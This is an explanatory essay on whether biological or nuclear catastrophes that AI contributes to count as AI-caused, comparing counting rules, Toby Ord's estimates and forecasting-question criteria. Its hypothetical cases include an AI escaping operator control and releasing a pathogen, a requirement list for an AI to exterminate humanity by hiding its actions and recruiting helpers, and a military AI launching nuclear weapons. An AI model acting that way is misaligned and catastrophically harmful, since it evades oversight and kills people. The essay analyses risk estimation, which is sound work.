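# When AI only contributes to a biological or nuclear catastrophe, does it count as AI-caused?

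## What could it mean to say that AI caused a catastrophe?

Estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually give the probability that AI will bring about human extinction, or some other global disaster, by a certain date. People in the field call a person's own estimate their p(doom). The term is informal and has no agreed definition. Some people use it to mean extinction, while others include any outcome about as bad. "Bring about" is also vague. Many of the disasters that people fear from AI would kill through something else, such as an engineered virus or a nuclear exchange, and would require human decisions along the way. Someone could count such a disaster in the estimate for AI, in the estimate for pandemics or nuclear war, or in both, and a p(doom) figure alone doesn't show which they chose.

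Four hypothetical cases show why it can be hard to say whether AI caused a catastrophe. In each, at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, a threshold forecasters commonly use for a "global catastrophe".

- A: An attacker releases a pathogen that an AI system helped him to design and grow.
- B: An AI early-warning system reports missiles that do not exist, and officers who believe the report launch nuclear weapons.
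- C: Two great powers fight over which of them will lead in AI, and the war turns nuclear. No AI system takes part in it.
- D: An AI system that has slipped out of its operators' control releases a pathogen.

Nearly everyone will say that AI caused the deaths in D. It is a case of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Case A is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. B and C fit neither label. In B, the officers mean to defend their country, and the warning system is wrong but not out of their control. In C, AI is only what the conflict is over.

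Part of the trouble is that "AI" refers to a technology, or an agent that acts through it, while "pandemic" and "nuclear war" refer to what kills people. A list with all three on it is a bit like a list of road dangers with "drunk drivers" next to "head-on collisions". Hundreds of AI researchers signed such a list in May 2023, a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, quotes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an opinion article about his team's attempt to work out how an AI could exterminate humanity. The team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change as possible instruments. The signatories had listed the first two as dangers separate from AI.

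The overlap is easy to miss because "risk" has several meanings. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the damage. "Pandemic risk" normally refers to an event, while "AI risk" often refers to a cause, so Case D can be both a pandemic and an AI catastrophe without contradiction. Someone who wants to enter it only once in a table has to choose a row.

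### Four tests

The narrowest rule asks whether an AI system was the acting party, meaning the one that took the fatal step. Only D passes. In B the officers launch the weapons, though the verdict would flip if they had handed the launch decision to the machine. Vermeer's project stays inside this rule. He concludes that an AI would need four things to finish off humanity: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems that do the killing, the ability to get people to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on once those people are gone. An AI system in case A needs none of them, since the attacker brings the objective and the hands. (Vermeer also asks only about extinction, a far higher bar than a tenth of humanity.)

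A looser rule counts a catastrophe as AI-caused if AI was the primary cause. This rule is intuitive and has the practical advantage of putting every catastrophe in exactly one row, but it requires ranking the causes, and the facts of a case do not determine the ranking. In A, the attacker is the primary cause if intention decides, because only he wanted people to die. But he had wanted the same thing a year earlier and could not do it, so if the test is what changed since then, the primary cause is the AI system. Lawyers face a related problem with proximate cause, but they use a stated test to decide whether a cause is close enough to the event to be held to have produced it, whereas the word "primary" does not specify a test.

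The but-for test avoids ranking causes. Something is a but-for cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it. AI is a but-for cause in A if the attacker would have failed on his own, in B if the officers would have held their fire, and in C if the two powers would otherwise have stayed at peace (rivals of that size might well have fought over something else). A drawback of the test is that the same deaths can have several but-for causes. Suppose the attack in A kills 900 million people. Nobody would have died without the attacker, or without the AI system if he really could not have managed without it. Each is therefore a but-for cause of all 900 million deaths, and adding the two tolls gives 1.8 billion, twice the number of dead. Both tolls are correct, but they need not sum to the total because the test is applied to each cause separately. The deaths could be split equally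 between the two causes, but the test gives no reason to prefer that split to any other.

The but-for test can also exclude a real contributor. If the attacker could have got the same help from a second AI system, or from two more years of reading, then the system he used was not a but-for cause of the attack, even though he followed its instructions at every step. The result depends heavily on whether one imagines the world without that one product, without any AI systems, or without AI for the next decade only.

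The widest rule counts any catastrophe to which AI contributed. A and B pass even if the AI system only saved the attacker a week or confirmed what the officers already believed. C passes if "AI" covers human rivalry over the technology as well as the behaviour of AI systems. Armies and laboratories use AI for more and more of their ordinary work, so this rule might eventually count almost every large catastrophe. But narrower rules can miss slow damage. Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" path on which many smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. The final shock might have nothing to do with AI, in which case a rule based only on who or what acted at the last step would not count the collapse as AI-caused.

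| | Acting party | Primary cause | But-for cause | Any contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: attacker with AI help | No | Disputable | Yes, if he would have failed alone | Yes |
| B: false AI warning | No | Arguably yes | Yes, if the officers would not have launched | Yes |
| C: war over AI | No | Probably not | Yes, if the powers would have kept the peace | Yes, if rivalry over AI counts |
| D: AI beyond control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

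Forecasting questions about AI catastrophes pick different columns of this table, and the choice changes the totals.

### Ord's risks and risk factors

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, offered a way to keep both kinds of answer in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. An existential catastrophe, in his sense, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one form of it. A collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever recovers is another, and so is a permanent future that people would never have chosen. An existential risk is a threat that could itself do this. An existential risk factor is something that raises the chance of such a catastrophe without having to be the catastrophe. (The short encyclopedia entry *Existential risk factor* adds the opposite term, "security factor", for whatever lowers the chance.)

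Ord took the idea from public health, where statisticians sort ill health by disease, such as cancer or heart disease, but also ask how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking is not itself a disease, but it contributes to several. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord says one can similarly divide the total risk into categories such as asteroids, pandemics and AI, or ask how the total across all categories would change if some condition went away.

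His main example is war between great powers. Such a war need not destroy humanity's potential, but the threat of it makes countries build weapons and stops them from cooperating against other dangers. To measure its contribution, Ord takes the total risk with the factor at its actual level and subtracts the total risk with the factor at its minimum. If $X$ is an existential catastrophe within the century and $f$ is the level of the factor, the contribution is

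$$\Pr(X \mid f = f_{\text{actual}}) - \Pr(X \mid f = f_{\text{min}})$$

Ord guesses that a guarantee against great-power war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk over the next hundred years. He puts the total risk at one in six, so great-power war contributes about one in sixty. That is far more than his estimate for all natural risks combined, about one in 10,000.

To illustrate the measure with invented numbers, suppose that 30 of 1,000 possible versions of the coming century end in existential catastrophe. In 10 of the 30, an AI system takes control and no pathogen is involved. In 12, attackers release a pathogen that they could have made without AI. In the other 8, they release one that they could make only with AI. Setting AI to its minimum, which here means no AI at all, prevents 18 catastrophes and leaves 12, so the contribution of AI is 3.0% minus 1.2%, or 1.8%. Setting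 engineered pathogens to their minimum instead prevents 20 catastrophes, so their contribution is 2.0%. The two contributions add up to 3.8%, more than the total risk of 3.0%, because the 8 catastrophes that required both AI and an engineered pathogen count towards both.

This is the but-for test again, applied to whole centuries rather than single events. Ord acknowledged to Wiblin and colleagues that factors "don't have to add to one", since they overlap: once you have removed one factor, removing a second reduces the risk by less than removing the second alone would. The subtraction also counts any good that AI does. If AI-designed vaccines had prevented a catastrophe in 3 further centuries, those 3 catastrophes would happen in the world without AI, and AI's contribution would drop from 1.8% to 1.5%. By contrast, a count of the catastrophes that AI helped to cause would stay at 18.

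A single thing can be both a risk and a risk factor. Ord gives climate change about a one in 1,000 chance of being an existential catastrophe in its own right, and guesses that it contributes between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor, mostly by straining governments and their relations with one another. He is wary of scenarios that require two disasters to coincide. Two independent one-in-a-hundred events coincide only once in 10,000 times, so the events in such a scenario need some link for it to add much risk. Case A has such a link, because the attacker seeks out the helpful AI system.

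### What the row for AI covers

Ord's best guesses for the next hundred years include these:

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total, with all other sources | 1 in 6 |

He means these estimates as orders of magnitude. They also assume that humanity comes to take the dangers somewhat more seriously. If it kept mostly ignoring them, he would put the total nearer one in three.

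Ord's one in ten is for unaligned AI, though people often quote it as his figure for AI in general. He multiplies a chance of about 50% that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. The calculation has no term for a human attacker helped by a chatbot, or for a false alarm in a missile bunker. The book mentions deliberate misuse of very powerful AI systems, and a slow slide into a future under AI control, as further threats. Neither has its own row in his table, and it is not clear whether Ord meant the one in ten to include them.

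The row is wide in another respect, because it includes futures in which humanity survives under an AI system's control. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming AI as an extinction risk, because an AI system that had seized control might well keep people alive. Such a future would still count as an existential catastrophe, but not as a global catastrophe in the sense used in the four cases, which requires a tenth of humanity to die.

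The nuclear row has the reverse problem. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute interview about the book, Ord says he sees a substantial risk of nuclear war over the century. His one in 1,000 covers only a nuclear war that destroys humanity's potential, and he guesses that humanity would survive even a full-scale exchange. So even if the wars in B and C killed a tenth of humanity or more, they would most probably not count toward any figure in his table. Rose Hadshar compares Ord's figures with those of a forecasting tournament, but cautions that his definition is broader and that his period runs to 2120 rather than 2100.

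Case A belongs with engineered pandemics in this scheme. The host of the Future of Life Institute interview sorts the risks the same way, putting "AI-enabled pandemics" next to pandemics from synthetic biology and listing unaligned AI separately. Ord does too in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. Under the heading of pandemics, before he turns to AI, he says that language models could make it easier for bad actors to learn how to engineer and release new pathogens, and that the risk from bioterrorism will rise unless developers remove these abilities from future systems. He denies that this changes the nature of the risk, since biotechnology was already spreading to people with less skill and simpler laboratories, and AI only speeds this up. This complicates the but-for test, because some of the attackers whom AI helps this decade would have managed without it in the next.

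Each catastrophe goes into only one row, so adding the rows doesn't count case A twice. The sum still needs a small correction for the chance that two catastrophes both happen. If they are independent, risks of 10% and 3.3% combine to 13.0%, not the 13.3% that addition gives. In a discussion of a paper by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, Adam Elga agrees that the odd effects of combining risks matter very little when every risk is close to zero, and notes that Ord makes the same point in an appendix to the book.

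In his 2024 talk, Ord repeats the table's old figures for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He gives no new ones, explaining that he had rounded the originals heavily and none had moved far. He says nuclear risk has risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms-control treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on disarmament. He doesn't list AI warning systems or a war over AI among the reasons. He had earlier given a number for great-power war as a risk factor and a range for climate change, but for AI as a factor in pandemics he gives only the direction of the effect.

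## What do forecasting questions count as AI-caused?

Forecasting questions usually come with resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the answer turned out to be yes or no. For AI catastrophes, these rules differ a great deal, so two people with identical beliefs about the future could give very different answers to questions with similar titles.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

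The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare and distant events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. The other 80 were experts, some of whom the institute found through organisations that work on existential risk. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams that debated the forecasts and wrote up the reasons on each side.

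Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so for questions running past 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' answers, as Hadshar explains. Where a question's wording was vague, participants therefore had an incentive to guess how everyone else would read it. People can check answers to short-range questions against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 such questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on which the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well overall.

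For the tournament's nuclear question, forecasters estimate the probability that "incidents involving nuclear weapons" will cause the deaths, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. The weapons must be a direct or proximate cause. The event still counts if the explosions kill fewer people than that but the nuclear winter kills enough others to pass the threshold. The criteria define "proximate" by a but-for test: without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons in the year before, the event would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely. One way to apply this is to imagine that the weapons had unexpectedly failed. If that would not have made the event much less likely, they were not a proximate cause. If reasonable people disagree about whether the event has occurred, a panel of experts decides.

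Lawyers usually treat these as two separate tests. Here the word "substantial" and the one-year limit do the work of discarding remote causes.

The tournament's AI questions use the same threshold of a tenth of humanity for a catastrophe, and a population below 5,000 for extinction. The extinction question asks whether AI will "cause" that outcome. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same institute, defines AI extinction as a fall in population below 5,000 with AI as "a proximate cause". The word "a" allows for other causes. If "proximate" means the same for AI as it did for nuclear weapons, the four cases would be classified as follows.

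In case A, AI counts as a cause if the attack would have been very unlikely without it. If the attacker could have switched to a rival AI product, the answer again depends on whether "AI" means the system he used or the whole technology. The nuclear criteria refer to the weapons "involved" in the event, which suggests the narrower reading. The one-year limit could also exclude AI if, for example, an attacker designed his pathogen with AI and then spent fourteen months growing and testing it without further help from AI.

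The test is hard to apply to Case B, because a bomb that fails does nothing, whereas a warning system that fails may report missiles that aren't there. The sensible reading is to imagine the system switched off. The officers would then see no missiles, so AI is a proximate cause unless they had some other reason to launch. Case C probably fails, since no AI system took part. One could reply that the two countries would have had nothing to fight over if both their AI programmes had failed, but that is a very broad reading of "involvement". Case D passes.

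The test allows a catastrophe to have more than one cause, so one event could resolve two questions. The Forecasting Research Institute chose "incidents involving nuclear weapons" over "nuclear war" to avoid arguments about what counts as a war and to include terrorist use. It excluded accidental detonations, but distinguished them from deliberate launches in response to a false alarm. Its example was the 1983 Petrov incident, in which a Soviet officer correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Under this test, case B would therefore count as both a nuclear catastrophe and an AI catastrophe. The organisers asked about the total risk of catastrophe separately, so this overlap does not inflate the total they report.

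Cases A and D overlap with the biological questions in the same way, except that some of the questions may not cover case D. The institute feared that teams would work out and write down dangerous ideas, so it put the questions on catastrophic pandemics in separate surveys, without written reasons, rather than in the main tournament. The main tournament included narrower questions about specific routes to harm, such as laboratory leaks and biological attacks by states or by non-state actors. The criteria define a non-state actor as an individual, group or organisation without official ties to a government. Case A easily fits this definition, but an AI system acting by itself, as in case D, may not. Bridget Williams, who wrote up these results with the institute, suggests this may be one reason why the experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters for pathogens overall but similar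 figures for the specific routes. Some experts may have been thinking of a pathogen released by an AI, which none of the route questions clearly covered.

### What the forecasters had in mind

The teams' written arguments, which Hadshar quotes, are some evidence of how participants read the AI questions. Many of the scenarios resemble case D. One team reported that many of its forecasters had mentioned a "super pathogen" that an AI might develop or release, by accident or on purpose. Another doubted that anyone "of any intelligence" could build and spread a biological weapon able to kill a tenth of humanity, especially without help from the people it was meant to kill. A third imagined a military computer virus that passes a simulated test of launching nuclear weapons at a foreign country, decides to prove itself with a real launch, and picks the first of May because the military parades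 will give it cover.

Other arguments are closer to case B. One forecaster expected militaries to use AI in strategic planning without understanding it, and thought this was making nuclear war more likely. One team wrote that militaries want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, and might hand more of the decision to AI because they wrongly believe it would be less likely to launch in error. Another team's list of risks from narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) included its use in war and in work with nuclear material or pathogens, which is broad enough to cover case A as well.

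So these participants did not treat "AI" and "nuclear weapons" or "pathogens" as mutually exclusive categories, but they may not all have used the same rule. Several argued for low numbers because humans would stay "in the loop" or because nobody would give an AI sole control of nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI system will launch missiles by itself, but it doesn't rule out case B, in which humans are in the loop and launch because they believe the AI system's output. Someone who found the argument decisive was probably counting only catastrophes in which AI itself takes the fatal step, which is a narrower rule than the but-for test.

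None of the quoted passages explicitly describes case A, in which an ordinary person uses an AI system to make a pathogen. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots that could coach an amateur were not yet a common worry, which may explain the omission.

The *Conditional Trees* study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, hints at a wider reading of "AI-caused". McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and forecasters and turned the interviews into 75 questions about possible warning signs. Eight forecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their view of AI extinction risk. One of the five most informative questions in the comparison set was whether extinction-level pathogens would become feasible, which suggests that the forecasters didn't count every pandemic as a biological risk rather than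 an AI risk. But they could have had in mind either an AI releasing the pathogen or a human attacker, so the result doesn't settle how they would have counted case A.

### "Failure-mode" on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where the public makes forecasts. Its *Ragnarök Question Series*, one of its older attempts to divide up global catastrophes, includes the question of whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". The series uses the same threshold for a global catastrophe as the tournament. A companion question about when an AI catastrophe will happen instead requires the catastrophe to be "principally due to the deployment of AI system(s)".

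Misuse can fit one of these two phrases but not the other. An AI system that explains to an attacker how to make a pathogen has been deployed, but whether it has failed depends on whose purposes we consider. If its developer trained it to refuse such requests, it has failed from the developer's point of view. If the attacker downloaded an open model and removed the refusals himself, it worked as its user wanted. A forecaster could reasonably count case A as "failure-mode" in the first situation but not in the second, even though the same number of people die in both.

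The word "principally" raises the same problem as identifying a primary cause. Case B meets the first phrase because a false alarm is an AI failure, but someone still has to rank the alarm against the officers' decision to believe it and the policy of keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes. Case D passes under both wordings, but case C should fail under either, since no AI system malfunctioned or took part.

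### Fault, blame and contribution

In 2024, the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini published a set of forecasting questions. One is how many thousands of deaths, or billions of dollars in damage, an AI system will cause within three days. The AI system must be the primary cause, and Carlini suggests thinking of the primary cause as whoever is "legally (or morally) at fault". Manifold, a site where people bet play money, reproduces the question as *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI*.

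Carlini gives the example of a bridge that collapses. If an AI system designed it and no human reviewed the design, AI caused the deaths. If an engineer who knew that the system makes mistakes reviewed the design and signed off on it, the engineer is at fault. By this standard, AI did not cause the deaths in Case A, because the attacker is at fault even if he could not have succeeded without AI. Case B depends on whether the officers resemble the engineer. They surely know that warning systems can be wrong, but an engineer has weeks to check a drawing, while officers who think that missiles are minutes away may have no real chance to review anything. Case C does not count as AI-caused, but Case D does if one is willing to say that an AI system, rather than its developer, can be at fault. Carlini seems willing to say so, since his example of self-driving cars counts their "at-fault" deaths.

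(The three-day limit is less of an obstacle for pandemics than it looks. A pandemic that killed 800 million people over five years would kill about 1.3 million of them in an average three days.)

The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, proposes a test of direct responsibility that doesn't depend on fault. An AI system is directly responsible if the number of steps someone must take between its output and the harm is below a threshold. A system that gives an attacker a recipe would be less likely to meet this test than one that gives an officer a false warning, because the attacker still has to buy materials, grow the pathogen and spread it, while the officer may only need to pass on an order.

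A market from 2026 comes close to reversing Carlini's rule. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* lets people bet on which developer would be to blame. If humans used the AI system as a tool, its criteria still assign responsibility to the organisation that built it, and not to the user, unless the AI played "only a trivial role". If several AI systems were necessary, all their developers count. So in a version of case A that killed everyone, the bridge example would put the attacker at fault, and this market would name the company behind his chatbot. (It could not pay anyone, of course, since it resolves only if humanity is gone.)

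Whether a case counts as AI-caused can also depend on how a risk catalogue defines its categories. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes an MIT study in which experts rated 24 risks from AI for the years 2025 to 2030. One of the five that stood out covers cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm, and explicitly includes using AI to develop weapons. Case A is therefore an AI risk by definition. It may also fall under another of the five, AI with dangerous capabilities, which also mentions weapons development. The threshold for a catastrophe is much lower than in the tournament, at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

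The MIT AI Risk Initiative's question on Manifold, *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035*, resolves yes only if official bodies or major news organisations state that the use or misuse of a deployed AI system was "a primary cause" of at least 1,000 deaths in one incident or a linked chain of incidents. They must not attribute the deaths solely to human error. The AI system must also have been directly involved in operations, for instance by controlling a weapon or by giving a specific go-ahead that people followed.

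Case B matches that description well. The mention of misuse helps case A qualify, and step-by-step laboratory instructions look like specific operational guidance, but an official report might well name the attacker as the main cause and the AI system as secondary. Even case D might not qualify if the model escaped while its developer was still testing it, because a system counts as deployed only if people actually use it in the real world.

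The market's creator has also ruled that deaths from self-driving cars can add up to the required 1,000, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. The market could therefore resolve "yes" after self-driving cars had caused 1,000 deaths and prevented several thousand others.

The widest definition, from a 2021 survey of AI risk researchers, covers existential catastrophes that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. It explicitly includes cases where AI was a risk factor, in roughly Ord's sense, as long as no catastrophe would have occurred without it. All four cases can qualify if they are bad enough to count as existential, even C, because a treaty on AI development might have kept the peace.

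The definition can also include catastrophes in which AI played no part. One reader pointed out that it seemed to cover a nuclear war that a well-behaved advanced AI system would have prevented had it been built in time. The organisers said they had intended this but should have stated it in the instructions, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases. The survey therefore combined the risks of building AI badly and of building it too late. Its scenarios also overlapped, and the organisers advised treating the results only as an indication of what researchers found most plausible.

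For the tournament row in the table below, we assume that the nuclear test applies to AI. The 2021 survey and the 2026 market cover only outcomes worse than those in the four cases, so for their rows we assume that the catastrophe was existential or killed everyone.

| | A: attacker with AI help | B: false AI warning | C: war over AI | D: AI beyond control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | Yes, if very unlikely without recent AI help | Yes, if the officers would have held fire | Probably not | Yes |
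| Ragnarök series | Open: is misuse a failure? | Open: was the alarm the principal cause? | No | Yes |
| Carlini's question | No | Open: could the officers check the warning? | No | Yes |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative market | Open: would reports call AI a primary cause? | Yes, if reports say so | No | Yes, if deployed and reported |
| 2021 survey | Yes, if avoidable through different AI choices | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
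| 2026 extinction market | Yes, unless AI's role was trivial | Yes, unless AI's role was trivial | Probably not | Yes |

### When nobody can establish what AI did

Even a perfectly clear rule can't be applied without facts, and large catastrophes destroy evidence. In case A, the attacker may have run an open model on his own laptop, so no company would have a record of it. Investigators could sequence the pathogen without learning who or what had suggested each change to it. If they recovered his conversations with the AI system, they would know that it had helped him, but they would still have to judge whether he would have failed without it, and he might be dead by then. In case B, the return strike might destroy the warning centre, and a surviving government would have strong reasons to keep the logs secret.

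Developers may hold some of the missing evidence, but outsiders can't count on getting it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for others to verify their claims or establish liability after harm. The paper is about law, but an expert panel trying to resolve a forecasting question would face much the same problem.

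People can also dispute whether the machine was AI. Investigators found that MCAS, an automated flight-control program, contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX that killed 346 people. MCAS acted on false sensor readings, but most people would not call it AI. If an early-warning system combined decades-old radar software with a newer machine-learning component, experts could agree on everything that happened in case B and still disagree about whether AI was involved.

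Question writers deal with missing evidence in different ways, and their choice affects what a forecast means. The tournament's nuclear question sends disputes to a panel. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of draft forecasting questions, proposes a similar "resolution council" willing to spend time on questions that are hard to settle. The MIT AI Risk Initiative market resolves to "no" if nobody documents a case by the deadline, so an AI-assisted attack would not count if AI's role in it stayed secret. Its forecasters therefore have to predict what investigators and journalists will find out as well as what AI will do. They also have to allow for the chance that a credible report wrongly blames AI, which could produce a "yes".

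The tournament's question on laboratory leaks does not require a "yes" or "no" answer. For any outbreak that kills at least 1,000 people, a panel estimates the probability that the pathogen escaped from a laboratory, and a 30% chance counts as 0.3 of an event. Williams explains that the question's writers had Covid in mind, whose origin remains in dispute. The same method could work for case A, with a panel estimating the chance that the attack depended on AI. It would not suit most questions about AI catastrophes, which have to end in "yes" or "no".

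## How much does the counting rule change the numbers?

In this invented example, there is a 12% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, divided into five parts that don't overlap. For simplicity, only humans release pathogens or launch nuclear weapons, and at most one catastrophe happens.

| Kind of catastrophe | Chance | AI was the acting party | AI was a but-for cause | AI contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
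| Loss of control, without biological or nuclear weapons | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Pandemic that needed AI | 2% | – | 2% | 2% |
| Nuclear war that needed AI | 1% | – | 1% | 1% |
| Nuclear war in which AI played a minor part | 2% | – | – | 2% |
| No AI involvement (1% pandemic, 2% nuclear war, 1% other) | 4% | – | – | – |
| Total | 12% | 3% | 6% | 8% |

The same beliefs give a figure for AI of 3%, 6% or 8%, depending on the counting rule. If AI also prevents catastrophes that would have added 1.5 percentage points, its net effect is 6 minus 1.5, or 4.5 points.

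Now suppose that a forecasting site uses the but-for rule for its AI category and sorts catastrophes by weapon for its other categories. AI gets 6 points, pandemics 3, nuclear war 5 and other causes 1. These add up to 15 points, or 125% of the true total of 12, because the 3 points of pandemics and nuclear wars that would not have happened without AI are counted twice.

### Shares that add up to more than 100%

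In the Ragnarök series on Metaculus, forecasters estimate the chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to each of seven possible causes. In one tally from 2024, the estimates added up to 132%: 34% for AI, 30% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 21% for other causes, 11% for natural pandemics, 6% for climate change or geoengineering, and 3% for nanotechnology.

Some forecasters probably counted the same catastrophe under both AI and a weapon, but the extra 32% has at least two other possible explanations.

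One is that several catastrophes could happen by 2100. If the questions allow for this, a nuclear war in 2040 and a pandemic in 2070 would each count once, and the shares could exceed 100% without double counting. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) reports that in May 2023 the site's forecasters gave a 38% chance of at least one global catastrophe by 2100. If catastrophes occur independently, that corresponds to an average of 0.48 catastrophes, since $1 - e^{-0.48} \approx 0.38$. Dividing that average among the seven causes in the proportions of the 2024 tally gives shares that add up to about 120%, so repeated catastrophes could account for more than half of the excess.

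The other explanation is that different people answer different questions. The AI question has 468 forecasters, the nuclear question 272 and the biotechnology question 222, and they need not agree with one another. The middle half of the answers to the nuclear question runs from 12% to 38%, so a change in who answers could easily move the sum by 20 points.

More recent figures are lower. The AI share was 25% in June 2026. Metaculus forecasters gave nuclear war 22% and climate change or geoengineering 10% in November 2025. They had given biotechnology 23% in July 2025, when nanotechnology stood at 2.5%. If natural pandemics and other causes have stayed at their 2024 levels, the seven shares now add up to about 115%. The AI share fell 21 points in three years, from 46% in May 2023, while the question's title stayed the same.

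### Separate medians in the tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a cleaner comparison, because largely the same people forecast all the risks. These are the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100, as Hadshar reports them:

| Cause | Death of over a tenth of humanity | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
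| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause (a separate question) | 9.05% | 1% |

The separate catastrophe figures add up to about 8%, less than the 9.05% for any cause. This doesn't show that the superforecasters avoided double counting, because medians need not add up even when every forecaster is consistent. For example, if one forecaster gives AI and nuclear war 1% each, another gives them 1% and 10%, and a third gives them 10% and 1%, the median for each risk is 1%. But the forecasters' totals are 2%, 11% and 11%, so the median total is 11%. The question about any cause also covers disasters that have no separate row.

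The medians give a rough upper limit on the effect of the counting rule. If every nuclear catastrophe and every engineered-pathogen catastrophe needed AI, and the superforecasters had counted none of them under AI, then including them all would more than triple the AI figure, from 2.13% to about 6.9%. The true effect must be much smaller, since nuclear war was possible long before AI. For extinction, the same assumptions would raise the AI figure only from 0.38% to 0.46%.

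The counting rule matters less for extinction because these forecasters think that nuclear wars and pandemics would almost always leave survivors. Metaculus forecasters agree, giving a nuclear catastrophe a 5% chance of killing at least 95% of humanity and a biological one 7%. The figure for an AI catastrophe was 68% in May 2023. But these numbers may also depend on a counting rule. If a forecaster counts the worst imaginable plagues as AI catastrophes because only an AI could design them, only the milder plagues are left to count as biological.

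The experts were more worried than the superforecasters. Those on AI gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the biorisk experts gave 3% for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens and 1% for extinction, though only seven of them completed the final survey. Counting all of the pathogen risk as AI-caused would raise the experts' AI catastrophe figure from 12% to 15%. Using the AI experts' forecast instead of the superforecasters' makes a much larger difference, raising the figure from about 2% to 12%. It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-term risks.

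Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They may have been counting the same scenarios several times, or they may have been more pessimistic overall.

### Splitting one estimate in two

The 2023 essay, entered in a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides AI risk into parts that cannot overlap. It assumes that by 2070 developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

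The calculation starts with two Metaculus forecasts, a 38% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 46% chance that such a catastrophe would be due to an AI failure-mode. Multiplying them gives a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe. Dividing that by 65%, an estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070, gives a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives.

The next step sorts these catastrophes by how fiercely developers compete, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several come to dominate, and whether the systems have the goals their developers intended. For each combination, the essay gives a judgment of how likely the catastrophe is to involve loss of control, and how likely humanity is to recover. Averaged over all the combinations, 35% of the catastrophes involve loss of control, and about 63% of those are unrecoverable. Of the others, about 35% are unrecoverable. The results, which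 contain small rounding errors, are:

| | Existential | Recoverable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 5.7% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Other AI-related | 6.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Total | 11.7% | 14.3% | 26.0% |

Counting only loss of control halves the estimated existential risk from AI and cuts the estimated risk of any AI-related catastrophe to about a third. As in the tournament, the rule matters more for less severe outcomes. Mixed cases count as loss of control. For example, if a power-seeking AI system degrades public debate until a nuclear war breaks out, the war goes in the first row.

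The essay applies its split to a Metaculus forecast that may not include both kinds of catastrophe. It treats "AI failure-mode" as covering everything related to AGI, including misuse. If the forecasters had only loss of control in mind, the entire 26% belongs in the first row. The existential risk from loss of control would then be about 16%, with misuse adding to that. Dividing by 65% also assumes that no AI catastrophe happens unless AGI arrives by 2070, but neither the chatbot in case A nor the warning system in case B has to be AGI.

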